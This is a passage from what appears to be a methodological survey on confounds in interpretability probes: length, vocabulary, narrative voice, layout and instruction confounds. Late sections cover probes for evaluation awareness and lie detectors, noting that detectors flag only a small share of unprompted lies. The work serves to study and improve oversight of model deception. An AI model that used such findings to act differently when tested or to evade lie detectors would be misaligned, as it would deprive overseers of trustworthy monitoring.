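Nabi therefore added an easier set of maths problems and a large collection of trivia questions, removed duplicates, and matched the two groups by length in bins 10 tokens wide. This produced 200 examples of each kind. Length then predicted the group much less accurately, though still better than chance. The groups still differed in vocabulary and subject, and a classifier given only which words occurred could tell them apart almost perfectly.

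A difference vector does not depend on how texts are paired, so matching within narrow bins works about as well as strict pairing and usually keeps more data.

Strict pairing is more useful as a check on a result from the full data. In *FreqBLiMP*, models were less accurate on sentences with rare words, possibly because those sentences had more tokens. Among pairs with exactly equal token counts, accuracy still fell by 2.7 percentage points on average, so token length doesn't explain the effect. Because only 20.7% of the pairs met that condition, and a different subset remained for each model, the paper treats the 2.7 points as a robustness check, not as an estimate of the effect's size.

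*Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) scores probes on pairs of sentences with the same number of tokens. The probes predict how many separate propositions a sentence contains from its embedding, a single vector that represents the whole sentence. Token count had a correlation of 0.81 with the correct number of propositions, higher than two of the three probes, so correlation alone could not show that those two had learned anything beyond length. Token count is useless on the equal-length pairs, but the probes could still identify which sentence had more propositions. CPIDR, an older program for counting propositions, scored 0.416 on these pairs, where chance is 0.5.

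### Token overlap within a pair

Two texts of equal length can still have no words in common. The usual measure of how much they share is the number of tokens that appear in both texts, divided by the number of distinct tokens that appear in either:

overlap = shared tokens / all distinct tokens

Statisticians call this the Jaccard index. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) applies it to words to measure how much two people adopt each other's expressions while describing abstract shapes.

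If each word counts as one token, "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad" share three tokens, "a", "chef" and "is". Together they contain five distinct tokens, those three plus "happy" and "sad", so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6.

Adding shared text raises the index without making the contrast any cleaner. Heidari and colleagues contrast "You are talking to a real user" with "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Both have seven words, and they share four of ten distinct words, an overlap of 0.4. If the same task description follows both lines and adds 30 new distinct words, the overlap rises to 34/40, or 0.85, but the same six words still differ. Listing the tokens that differ is therefore useful as well as giving the index.

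The list is also useful because the index scores each pair separately, so it can miss a word that is much more common in one condition. A word that appears in 80 of 100 fearful scenarios and 10 of the neutral ones is a confound even if the overlap within each pair is high. Counting how often each word occurs in each condition will reveal it.

### One-word edits and rewritten scenarios

Even a minimal pair, which differs in a single word and seems to be the ideal match, can leave that word as a confound. The pairs about chefs and teachers in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* have the same subject, grammar and layout, and differ only in the word that names the emotion. That word is also the last in the sentence, and the researchers take the activation at the last token. Before the first layer, the difference between the two activations is therefore just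 the difference between the model's vectors for "happy" and "sad". Later layers add context, but the word is still a large part of what the vector can represent. This matters less for studying whether vectors from text can steer images than for claiming that a model has an internal state of happiness.

Adding the same ending to both sentences, such as "and is walking home", would at least move the reading to a token they share. The word "happy" can still influence that reading through attention.

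Minimal pairs can also differ in length. The same study has pairs for distance, such as "a flower is far away" and "a flower is nearby". The "far" sentence is always one word longer, so the length difference doesn't average out.

The alternative is to rewrite the situation. Here is an invented pair:

*Fearful:* "The engineer will erase you tonight and keep no copy."

*Neutral:* "The engineer will back you up tonight and keep one copy."

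Neither text names an emotion. They share 8 of 13 distinct words, an overlap of 0.62, which is about the same as for the chefs. But now "erase" and "no" appear only in one text, "back", "up" and "one" appear only in the other, and the neutral text is one word longer. Keeman builds longer pairs the same way, using scenes that convey an emotion without naming it. The neutral version keeps the characters, objects, setting, sentence structure and approximate word count, but replaces the threat or loss with something routine.

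Changing a single word, such as "happy" to "sad", keeps everything the same except the word most likely to mislead. Rewriting the scenario avoids that word but lets several others vary. Rewriting is usually better for finding an attitude, because the remaining differences can change from pair to pair and average out, while the difference between "happy" and "sad" can't. This only works if the writer varies them. If every fearful scenario involves deletion, "erase" and its synonyms will mislead in the same way as "sad".

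Researchers can also test a vector derived from one kind of pair on the other kind. If a vector from rewritten scenarios also separates one-word pairs, it probably doesn't just reflect the words that happened to differ in the scenarios. If a vector from one-word pairs fails to separate rewritten scenarios, it may well represent only the word.

### Overlap between training and test items

High overlap is desirable within a pair, but between training and test items it can distort the score in either direction. Suppose a researcher writes ten versions of the fearful hospital scenario and splits all the stimuli at random, so that some versions end up in the training set and some in the test set. A probe that has learned to associate St Brannock's Hospital with fear will do well on the test without having learned anything general.

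Matched pairs can also make the score too low. If the fearful hospital scenario is in the training set and its neutral partner is in the test set, the learned association between hospitals and fear makes the probe classify the neutral text as fearful. If enough pairs are split between the two sets, a probe can score below chance even on data that contain the attitude.

The remedy is to split the data by scenario, so that all versions of a scenario, fearful and neutral, go into the same part. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) uses a similar split to test whether probes for correct answers detect correctness or only the model's own opinion of its answer. Each question has one correct and one incorrect answer from the model. Lu divides the questions into five groups, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so both answers to a question stay together.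 Lu also resamples whole questions when estimating confidence intervals. With scenarios, resampling individual versions would treat ten versions of each of 100 scenarios as 1,000 independent observations, and the intervals would be too narrow.

Splitting by scenario doesn't help if different scenarios share their vocabulary. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* avoids this by dividing 280 nouns into 70 blocks of four, with no noun in more than one block, and building 32 sentence pairs from each block. The equivalent for fear would be to keep all the hospital scenarios, or all the threats of deletion, on the same side of the split.

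*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compares the accuracy of grammar probes across 40 sets of sentences from a grammar benchmark, where several sets can target the same grammatical phenomenon. Accuracy correlated with how similar the sets were in length and vocabulary when the researchers took activations at the critical word or the end of the sentence, but not when they took them before the critical word. Part of what looks like generalisation may therefore come from resemblance between the training and test sentences.

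The test set needs matched conditions too. Heidari and colleagues build their direction from 16 pairs and test it on other data, so the two sets share no items. But the test compares prompts from an honesty benchmark with everyday chat messages, which they acknowledge differ in topic, style and length. They argue that the direction is unlikely to depend on such features because the 16 pairs hold style and content fixed. This is a reasonable defence of the direction, but length could still affect the test score, because a direction built from balanced pairs can overlap with the direction for length.

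### Reporting the balance

Many papers simply describe their stimuli as matched. Heidari and colleagues describe their 16 pairs as matched in style, length and topic. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences for each of five personality traits and describes them as matched for length, topic and syntactic structure. These descriptions may be accurate, but a reader can't tell from them whether the lengths agree to within one token or ten, or whether one side is always longer.

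A few figures would settle it. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* lists the token count of every instruction text and its control under two tokenizers, and all the differences are below 1%. That is practical for four pairs. For larger sets, a paper can give the standardised mean difference in length before and after matching:

standardised mean difference = (mean length with the attitude − mean length without it) / standard deviation

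The standard deviation here is the typical one within a condition. In the invented table of bins, the conditions differ by 22 tokens before matching and the standard deviation is about 17, so the standardised difference is 1.3. If, after matching, the fearful scenarios are still 3 tokens longer because they sit higher within their bins, the standardised difference is 0.18. With bell-shaped distributions, length alone would then reach an AUROC of about 0.55.

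The mean length isn't enough, because the effect of length needn't be proportional. Suppose every neutral text has 50 tokens, while half the fearful texts have 20 and half have 80. Both conditions average 50 tokens, but the evenly spread attention head gives the start marker an average share of 2% in the neutral texts and 3.1% in the fearful ones. Papers should also give the standard deviation for each condition or, better, plot both distributions.

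For pairs, the report should include both the signed average difference in length and the average size of the difference. If the fearful text is 5 tokens longer in half the pairs and 5 tokens shorter in the rest, the signed average is 0 and the average size is 5. The signed average matters most for a difference vector, but the differences within pairs still add noise. The report should also include the number of texts before and after matching, the typical token overlap, the words that differ most often between the conditions, and whether the training and test sets share scenarios.

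A significance test is a poor substitute for these figures. With 16 stimuli per condition, a t-test would miss a length difference of half a standard deviation about seven times out of ten. The paper could then report "no significant difference in length" even though the difference vector would still include the effect of length.

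## Evoking an attitude without the words that name it

If a scenario contains "I am furious", a probe may detect only the word "furious", even when the scenarios are matched on length. One remedy is to describe a situation that would make someone angry without using any word for anger.

Language models don't reliably avoid words that name an attitude, even when told to. Sofroniew and colleagues' prompt for their emotion stories banned the name of the emotion and its direct synonyms. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used texts from a replication that gave this prompt to a much smaller model. Of the 1,300 texts, 493 were unusable, almost all because they named an emotion.

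### Writing the vignettes

Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote such scenarios by hand. The collection, AIPsy-Affect, has 480 short texts, or vignettes, all in the third person.

| Part | Texts | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional | 192 | 8 emotions in 6 domains, 4 vignettes each |
| Matched neutral | 192 | One for each emotional vignette |
| Moderate | 48 | Milder situations, in 3 of the domains |
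| Vivid neutral | 48 | Detailed scenes with nothing at stake for anyone |

The emotions are rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. The domains are kinds of situation, such as financial betrayal or medical failure, and each must produce all eight emotions. Financial betrayal can lead to rage if a trusted person steals, or to grief if someone loses an inheritance. With only two or three domains, it would be hard to tell a representation of rage from one of money trouble.

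A rage vignette may not contain any adjective for anger, such as "furious", "livid" or "seething", related forms such as "fury", or phrases such as "lost his temper". Keeman compared each draft with lists of emotion words, then ran a sentiment scorer, and rewrote whatever either check flagged. Each vignette is paired with a neutral one that describes the same scene with routine events.

In one rage vignette, a father has thrown papers across the floor. They show that his daughter's college fund is empty and that his brother signed for six withdrawals over nine months, each just too small to trigger a report. In the week of the latest withdrawal, the brother sat at the father's table and advised him to save more for the girl. The father picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. In the neutral version, the father has sorted the papers on the table, the fund has grown by 4%, and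 the brother is a co-signatory of an account with six automatic deposits. The father picks up his phone to check the account, then adds the figures to a spreadsheet.

Both versions have about 80 words, and neither names an emotion. But they share only 36 of 92 distinct words, an overlap of 0.39, which is lower than the 0.6 for "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". "Thrown", "zero" and "withdrawal" appear only in the angry version, and "grown", "deposits" and "automatic" only in the neutral one. They also differ in rhythm, since the angry version ends with three five-word sentences and the neutral one with one 24-word sentence.

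One person wrote all of the emotional vignettes, so such words and clipped endings may well recur across them, in which case they wouldn't average out.

### What existing text tools detect

Keeman used three existing programs to check for leftover emotion words. VADER scores sentiment using a list of positive and negative words and a few rules. The NRC Emotion Lexicon assigns about 14,000 words to emotion categories. The third, DistilRoBERTa, is a small language model trained on Reddit comments to sort texts into seven emotion classes. Unlike the other two, it takes context into account. For comparison, Keeman ran all three programs on 90 texts from an existing collection in which people describe their feelings explicitly.

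VADER rated the emotional vignettes as more negative than the neutral ones (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰). Keeman found that none of the 441 strongly positive or negative words behind these scores names an emotion. The most frequent were "hand" and "block", and others included "death", "died" and "approved". VADER's median score had the wrong sign for six of the eight emotions, including amazement (−0.45) and rage and grief (both slightly above zero).

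By the NRC lexicon's word list, emotion words were slightly less common in the emotional vignettes (6.0% of words) than in the neutral ones (7.1%). Negative words were a little more common in the emotional vignettes (1.3% against 0.9%). The lexicon was also nearly useless for telling the eight emotions apart.

DistilRoBERTa gave the emotional vignettes an average probability of 0.44 of being emotional, compared with 0.24 for the neutral ones. But it identified the correct emotion for only 5.2% of them, compared with 82.5% of the texts with explicit emotion words. Random guessing among seven classes would give 14.3%. Accuracy can fall below that because one class is "neutral", which is never correct for an emotional vignette. The classifier also leaned towards disgust for most of the target emotions.

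Keeman concludes that the emotion is in the situation, not the vocabulary. The p-values make the case look stronger than it is, because they don't show how close the three programs are. Keeman also gives the Mann–Whitney statistic for each comparison, and dividing it by the number of pairs (192 × 192) gives the AUROC.

| Program and measure | AUROC, emotional against neutral |
| --- | --- |
| VADER, negativity of the text | 0.69 |
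| NRC lexicon, share of negative words | 0.61 |
| DistilRoBERTa, probability of any emotion | 0.73 |

VADER, which mostly looks up words, separates the two sets nearly as well as a classifier that uses whole sentences. It also separates the vivid neutral scenes, which describe things like a lathe cutting brass, from the matched neutral texts at about 0.68. As Keeman says, VADER is therefore not detecting emotion in these texts, but its scores reflect a difference in vocabulary that a probe could use.

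### Detection without keywords in six models

The vignettes grew out of an earlier experiment. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) used 96 emotional vignettes from three domains, each paired with a neutral one, and 80 texts with explicit emotion words. It tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each prompt gave two solved examples of emotion classification, then the vignette, and ended in "Answer:". Keeman trained logistic-regression probes at every layer on the activation at that final colon.

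Probes for telling emotional from neutral vignettes reached an AUROC of 1.000 in all six models, between 9% and 38% of the way through the layers. Telling the eight emotions apart was harder. The best probes scored 0.999 or 1.000 when the text contained emotion words. Without those words, scores dropped by 1% to 7%, ranging from 0.933 in the smallest instruction-tuned model to 0.989 in one of the largest. Keeman concludes that models detect emotional content without keywords but partly rely on keywords to identify the emotion.

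Other results from the same study show how much emotion words affect the models. When Keeman switched off one attention layer at a time in the smallest instruction-tuned model, accuracy fell by more than 20% for only one of the 16 layers on texts with emotion words, but for 12 of them on texts without. In four of the six models, activations clustered more by whether the text contained emotion words than by which emotion it conveyed.

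Keeman also tested probes for the eight emotions on the kind of text they were not trained on. Probes trained on texts with emotion words scored 0.81 to 0.94 on the keyword-free vignettes, while probes trained on the vignettes scored 0.92 to 0.96 on the texts with emotion words. Keeman takes this to mean that the vignettes capture a purer emotion signal, but in the 8B and 9B models most of the advantage comes from texts with emotion words being easier to classify. Compared with probes trained and tested on the same kind of text, scores in those models were about 5 to 7 points lower on the vignettes and 4 to 5 points lower on the texts with emotion words.

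A perfect score could also mean that the probe detects vivid writing, since the emotional vignettes are richer than their neutral partners. To test this, Keeman wrote 24 vivid scenes without emotional content, about subjects such as watchmaking, tidal flats and a warehouse. On average, the probe from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave these scenes a 0.04 probability of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional vignettes. It classified none of the 24 as emotional, and the highest probability was 0.34, for a description of a salt flat.

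The comparison with 0.999 is unfair, because the probe was trained on those emotional vignettes and had never seen the vivid scenes. But the 0.04 on those unseen scenes is good evidence that vividness alone doesn't produce a high score, at least in this model.

### What situational words could still explain

In AIPsy-Affect, Keeman claims that a representation separating the emotional vignettes from their neutral partners cannot rely on emotion keywords, and the checks support this. *Whether, Not Which* makes the stronger claim that emotion detection is not a by-product of lexical statistics, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

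A lexicon applies preset scores to only the words on its list, whereas a probe can learn to use any word that is more common in one condition. Even weak differences add up. Suppose there are 40 situational words, like "withdrawal" or "died", and each occurs in 15% of the emotional vignettes and 5% of the neutral ones. The presence of any one word gives an AUROC of only 0.55, but if the words occur independently, counting how many of the 40 are present gives about 0.93. This count doesn't use sentiment scores, so it separates the conditions even though VADER gives rage and amazement the wrong sign.

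The early perfect score fits this explanation as well as Keeman's. One attention step can bring something close to an average of the earlier words into the last position, and a few layers are enough to refine it. The vivid scenes don't rule it out either. A text about watchmaking contains neither a vivid betrayal nor the words "withdrawal" and "died", so a probe that relies on such words would also give it a low score.

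The vivid scenes averaged 0.32 at the lowest layer, and a few exceeded 0.5, which suggests that vocabulary plays some part. Keeman describes the probe at that layer as "effectively a bag-of-words classifier" (one that ignores word order) and argues that the drop to 0.04 in later layers shows the model working out the meaning. This may be right, but Keeman trained a separate probe for each layer, and the later layers may simply represent the vocabulary more cleanly.

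The direct test would be to train a classifier on the words of these vignettes, without activations, and see how close it comes to 1.000. Keeman doesn't report one for AIPsy-Affect. The nearest evidence is from the replicated emotion stories, which never name the emotion. Barenholtz identified 12 emotions in them from averaged word vectors, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88. The result for Keeman's vignettes could be higher or lower, since the writer and the contrast are different.

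Some situational words can't be removed. A story about theft needs some words for theft, which help make it a story about betrayal. But the neutral version can often use the same words in a harmless context. For example, the father's fund could have a zero balance after six withdrawals because he has just paid his daughter's last tuition bill. A word-based classifier would then have much less evidence for telling the two versions apart, while a reader would still find nothing to be angry about in the neutral one.

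In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a pain direction in 25 models by contrasting sentences about painful situations with several types of control, such as fear and harmless bodily sensations. To check that the direction didn't just represent injury, they added sentences that describe an injury but say that the person feels no pain. On a standardised scale, painful sentences scored about +0.7 to +0.9 and the painless injuries between −0.4 and +0.3. In every model, the painless injuries scored above all the other controls, so describing an injury accounts for part of the score but not most of it. The remaining gap is still confounded with vocabulary, because only the painless sentences say that nothing hurts.

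Keeman acknowledges several weaknesses in the vignettes. They are all in English, and a single clinical psychologist wrote them. The loathing vignettes are the most likely to contain indirect cues. In one, someone calls a child a "scheduling problem", a cold phrase that may often appear alongside disgust in a model's training data. The admiration and amazement vignettes may simply be more interesting than their neutral partners. Keeman also notes that no independent panel checked whether readers perceive the intended emotion in the original 96. The vignettes are public, so other researchers can rate them or train the missing classifier.

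### Tracing a probe's score back to words

Researchers can also trace a probe's score back through the model to see what produces it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, approximate the MLPs with sparse features, each active on only a small share of texts. The texts that activate a feature give an idea of what it detects. The team then calculates how much each feature contributes, through the later layers, to the probe's score on a given prompt.

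They did this for toxicity and sentiment, among other concepts, in Gemma-2-2B. The toxicity probe was a difference vector computed from 5,000 toxic sentences and 5,000 polite ones. Two features in the first layer dominated its score, one that responds to insults about people's intelligence or sanity and one that responds to expletives and slurs. Each was present in about half of the 100 prompts. A regression using only which features were present in a prompt predicted the ranking of the probe scores with a correlation of at least 0.66 at every layer and 0.86 at the best one.

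This probe seems to work much like a list of offensive words, which is unsurprising given its training data. The data come from pairs in which someone has rewritten a toxic sentence politely. Rewriting removes the insults and expletives, so they end up on the toxic side of the contrast, just as "happy" is always on one side of the sentences about chefs. Palit and colleagues argue that the shared topic prevents the probe from relying on topical keywords, but the probe can still rely on offensive words.

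For the sentiment probe, however, the same kind of regression explained at most 23% of the variation in scores, and only 8% at the layer Palit and colleagues used for their main analysis. The most influential feature was present in 87 of 100 film reviews and about equally active in positive and negative ones. Another responded to superlatives, even when they were part of proper names. Palit and colleagues suggest that a review's sentiment depends on whole sentences, including their metaphors and negations.

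The unexplained part may not be sentence meaning, because the regression ignored how strongly features were active and had 100 prompts for 100 features. The descriptions of the features are also uncertain. Palit and colleagues interpret the most influential sentiment feature as a sign of film-review style in the sentiment data, but link the same feature to expletives and slurs in the toxicity data.

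Removing features gives more direct evidence than a regression. When Palit and colleagues removed about 190 features that contributed to the toxicity score but not to the choice of the next word, the average score fell from 103 to 41 and the model's next word stayed the same. So the features as a group cause much of the score, though the test doesn't isolate the effect of the two in the first layer. A similar analysis of a probe trained on Keeman's vignettes could show whether its score depends on early features for words like "died".

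### Whose emotion the text describes

All of Keeman's vignettes are about people other than the model. In one, a father finds out that his brother has robbed his daughter. Keeman warns that models may process first-person texts differently, and research on pain suggests that they do.

Tagliabue and colleagues wrote their sentences in matched first-person and third-person versions. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) built a separate pain direction from each version in three models. Ferrara then measured how far the sentences extend along the first-person direction, relative to control sentences in the same grammatical person.

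| Model | Cosine between the two directions | First-person pain | Third-person pain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.67 | 34.5 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.63 | 115.6 | 61.3 |

The scales differ between models, so scores can only be compared within a row. In each model, "my" pain scores about twice as high as "their" pain. Pronouns alone explain little of this difference, since the direction separates first-person from third-person pain sentences with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86, but only 0.58 to 0.63 for control sentences with the same change of person.

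The difference hardly affects detection, because the first-person direction still separates third-person pain from third-person controls with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97. But a cosine of about 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the two directions are far from interchangeable for steering or for measuring how strongly a model represents an emotion. If the emotional scenarios are mostly in the first person and the neutral ones mostly in the third, narrative voice is also a confound.

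The evidence is weaker for emotions other than pain. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) chose third-person passages on the grounds that role-play and first-person generation can shift the extracted direction. The earlier Jeong paper cited for this compares passages that a model reads with stories that it writes, rather than comparing narrative voices. The newer paper finds a large difference between reading and writing. The pattern of similarities among emotion vectors from one method correlated with the pattern from the other at only 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. But the two methods also took activations from different tokens and layers, so these figures don't establish whether narrative voice matters.

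Even a first-person direction may not represent something happening to the model. Tagliabue and colleagues report that their pain direction responds to harm aimed at the model but not to suffering a user describes. Ferrara tested this with 20 insults and threats, each in three versions: addressed to the assistant, meant for a coworker, or said to the user by a partner. Ferrara compared each version with neutral requests in the same frame to cancel out the effect of the frame's wording.

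At the late layer where Ferrara had built the direction, harm to the assistant raised the score in all three models, but harm to the coworker or the user raised it more. Tagliabue and colleagues had used middle layers and different scenarios, so Ferrara rebuilt the direction at every layer. Harm to the assistant then scored clearly highest in 15 of Qwen2.5-32B's 64 layers, mostly early ones, and in only 3 of Llama's 32.

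A researcher looking for the model's own fear therefore can't assume that stories about frightened people will give the right direction. Scenarios that address the model as "you" are a closer match, as long as the neutral scenarios also address it as "you". Changing only the target of the threat, as Ferrara did, also keeps the threatening words the same in both conditions.

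## Crossing layout, instructions, names and topics with the attitude

Matching works when both conditions can share a value of the feature, such as a length of 60 to 80 tokens. Layout is harder to match, because using a single layout would make either the tests or the everyday requests unusual. Researchers can instead use each layout equally often in both conditions. Experimenters call this crossing the feature with the condition, and it produces a factorial design.

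### Why a crossed feature cancels

Suppose a researcher writes half of the fearful scenarios and half of the neutral ones as emails, and the rest as chat messages. As before, all the stimuli share m, and the attitude contributes u. The email layout contributes d.

| | Email | Chat message | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fearful | m + u + d | m + u | m + u + d/2 |
| Neutral | m + d | m | m + d/2 |

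The layout still affects the activation of every email, but it adds d/2 to both averages, so their difference is just u. If 90% of the fearful scenarios and 10% of the neutral ones were emails, the difference would be u + 0.8d.

The two layouts don't have to be equally common, as long as each makes up the same share of every condition. For example, 70% of the stimuli in each condition could be emails. If some cells of the table end up smaller than others, the researcher can average within each cell and then weight the cells equally.

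The calculation assumes that the email layout makes the same contribution to fearful and neutral scenarios. If the model represents fear differently in emails, the fearful emails have an extra contribution i, and the difference vector becomes u + i/2. This is the average effect of fear over the two layouts, and it may not describe either one well. To check, the researcher can compute separate difference vectors for the emails and the chat messages. With enough stimuli in each layout, a low cosine between the two vectors means that the effect of fear differs between layouts.

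Every additional two-way feature doubles the number of cells. Crossing the attitude with five such features gives 64 cells, so 320 stimuli would leave only five per cell. With that many features, it is more practical to write the scenarios in pairs and give both scenarios in each pair the same randomly chosen features.

### Rotating names and topics

Names differ in their associations and token counts. Using the same name in both scenarios of a pair removes these differences. If the scenarios aren't paired, the researcher can rotate a fixed set of names through them. In this invented example, every name moves one column to the left in each round.

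| Round | Hospital (fearful) | Factory (fearful) | Invoices (neutral) | Archive (neutral) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amara | Boris | Carla | Deng |
| 2 | Boris | Carla | Deng | Amara |
| 3 | Carla | Deng | Amara | Boris |
| 4 | Deng | Amara | Boris | Carla |

After four rounds, each name has appeared once in every scenario and twice in each condition, so the names contribute equally to both averages. With just two rounds, Boris would appear only in fearful scenarios and Deng only in neutral ones.

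The researcher has to swap the names in finished text, because if a language model writes a new story for each name, the name may change the rest of the story too. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes a design that separates the effect of reading a name from the name's effect on the writing. A language model writes some texts from evidence with real names and others from anonymised evidence. A fixed one-to-one list then replaces the real names in the first group with fictional ones and puts real names into the second group, leaving all other words unchanged. Comparing two versions of the same text gives the effect of reading the name. Comparing texts from the two groups that both show real names gives the effect on the writing.

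Researchers can also cross topics with the attitude, as Keeman did with the six domains, as long as each topic can occur both with and without it. Some combinations are implausible, such as terror at a routine stationery order. Leaving such a topic out is safer than using it in only one condition.

### A test detector that followed layout

Devbunova applied a crossed design to evaluation awareness. The four groups of prompts came from these sources:

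| | Evaluation | Everyday use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark layout | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ChatGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual layout | Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning dataset | First messages from real ChatGPT conversations |

For the rewritten group, Devbunova sorted the ChatGPT messages by the kind of reasoning they needed and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite only those that suited a benchmark. The instructions for multiple-choice rewrites required exactly four options, with no hint about the correct one and no mention of a test.

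Devbunova then trained two kinds of probe. The standard probe learned from benchmark questions and ordinary ChatGPT messages, the usual contrast in earlier work. The paired probe learned from all four groups. These are the percentages of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24:

| Group | Standard probe | Paired probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
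| Dialogue openings | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ChatGPT messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ChatGPT messages as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications matched layout almost perfectly and did not vary with purpose. Results at the other layers were nearly the same. Length doesn't explain the result, because Devbunova had matched the probe's training data on length. Tone doesn't explain it either, since the probe classified about 0% of the ChatGPT messages as evaluation after DeepSeek made them sound academic but kept them free-form.

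The 94.5% comes from a repaired dataset. Some of the original rewrites included answers that DeepSeek had filled in, and the standard probe classified only 55–70% of that version as evaluation. After Devbunova removed the answers, the figure rose to 94–95%. For rewrites that also had an academic tone, it rose from 51–68% to 88–91%. This may be because the probe reads the last token, and filling in an answer changes how the question ends. The filled-in answers had made the probe look less dependent on layout than it was, so rewriting errors can hide a confound as well as create one.

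Some of the 94.5% may not be errors, either. The rewritten prompts count as everyday use because of their source, but a person given a bare four-option question would probably take it for a test. Benchmark layout is therefore partly a confound and partly real evidence of being tested.

### What the paired probe may have learned

Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the purpose of a prompt once training separates purpose from layout. But each group of prompts comes from its own sources, and Devbunova tested the paired probe on a random 20% of the same data. The probe could therefore succeed by recognising MuTual dialogues or DeepSeek's writing style rather than purpose.

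A linear probe can easily do this, because Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions. If the four groups form tight clusters whose centres don't all lie in one plane, some linear probe can separate them under any grouping. Four groups can be split into two pairs in three ways: by purpose, by layout and diagonally. The diagonal split is a simple control because it corresponds to no sensible concept. It puts benchmark questions with ordinary ChatGPT messages, and dialogue openings with rewritten ChatGPT messages. If a probe learns this split as well as it learns purpose, its high accuracy on purpose is weak evidence.

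The dialogue openings give particular reason for doubt. Devbunova describes them as only approximating a conversational test. The first line of a dialogue usually gives no sign that someone is testing a model, yet the paired probe classified 100% of these openings as evaluation. They were also shorter than the other prompts.

Devbunova also tested both probes on 920 prompts from other sources, the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. That may be reasonable, since these prompts are harmful requests in ordinary language, but it gives no sign that the paired probe recognises tests in general. A better check would be to leave whole sources out of training, for example by testing on a new set of conversational evaluations. Having DeepSeek paraphrase the other three groups as well, without changing their layout, would stop its style from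 distinguishing one group from the rest.

### The same prompts in other models

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used Devbunova's prompts in a larger study of open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They first measured how well the models themselves could judge whether a prompt was a test. The best AUROC was 0.714 on chat transcripts and 0.622 on the crossed prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.644 to 0.491. The models' answers therefore also depended heavily on layout.

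They also trained probes on a separate set of contrasting prompts and tested them on the crossed ones. Across ten Gemma models, the best layer gave AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75, while the average over layers was between 0.46 and 0.60. This is a fairer test than Devbunova's random split because the probes were trained and tested on different datasets. The results suggest a modest signal at best, especially since the higher figures come from picking the best layer after testing.

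Nayan and colleagues are more optimistic and infer that rewriting a question disrupts the model's answer but leaves its internal representation intact. They trained a logistic-regression probe on questions that ask a model whether it is being tested or deployed, then rewrote the held-out questions. The accuracy of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's own answers fell from 0.575 to as low as 0.338, but the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above.

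However, these rewrites mostly test robustness to extra text. One adds output format instructions to the end of the prompt, and the others add a passage to the beginning, such as a statement that the assistant is being tested. The original question stays in place, so any wording that distinguished the two conditions remains.

A difference-of-means probe stayed near chance on the same questions, which Nayan and colleagues take as evidence that the training and test sets don't share items. But the contrast between the two probes doesn't rule out shared items, because logistic regression can exploit small, consistent cues, including near-duplicate wording, that a difference of means misses. In the same model, probes trained on the separate data reached only 0.71 on the original questions and about 0.68 to 0.76 on the changed ones, even at the best layer.

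### Instructions to lie

The easiest way to get a language model to lie is to instruct it to, but if only the lies follow such an instruction, a probe trained to detect lying may detect the instruction instead. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) quantifies this problem with γ, the rate at which the instruction label and the lying label agree. If the model always obeys, γ is 1, and no amount of such training data can distinguish a probe for lying from a probe for the instruction.

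Using the same statements under both instructions breaks the link. If a share f of the statements is false, the labels agree on 1 − f of the cases under the honest instruction and on f of them under the dishonest one:

γ = ½[(1 − f) + f] = 0.5

The instruction then gives no information about whether a statement is false. But if the researcher wants to detect an intention to deceive and defines that intention by the instruction, γ is still 1.

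Another approach pairs each prompt with both a truthful and a deceptive answer. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built DolusChat this way, with 65,000 pairs of answers written by larger models. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, later had Llama models write their own answers to DolusChat prompts, sometimes with an added instruction to deceive, and recorded which lies followed such an instruction.

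The detector's overall AUROC on these answers was 0.94 for the 8B model and 0.98 for the 70B model. To compare the two kinds of lie, Hollinsworth and colleagues measured how often a lie scored above the truthful answer to the same prompt. For lies under instruction, the result was between 0.90 and 1.00. For unprompted lies it was much lower:

| Detector trained on | 8B model | 70B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
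| The model's own answers | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| The original DolusChat answers | 0.54 | 0.53 |

At the threshold used, the detector flagged only 9% of the 8B model's unprompted lies and 2% of the 70B model's.

The overall score barely reflects this because few of the lies were unprompted, 271 of 2,979 for the 8B model and 122 of 2,928 for the 70B model. When two kinds of lie are compared with the same set of truthful responses, the pooled AUROC is the average of their separate AUROCs, weighted by frequency. A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 on instructed lies and 0.5 on the 9% that are unprompted would still score 0.94 overall.

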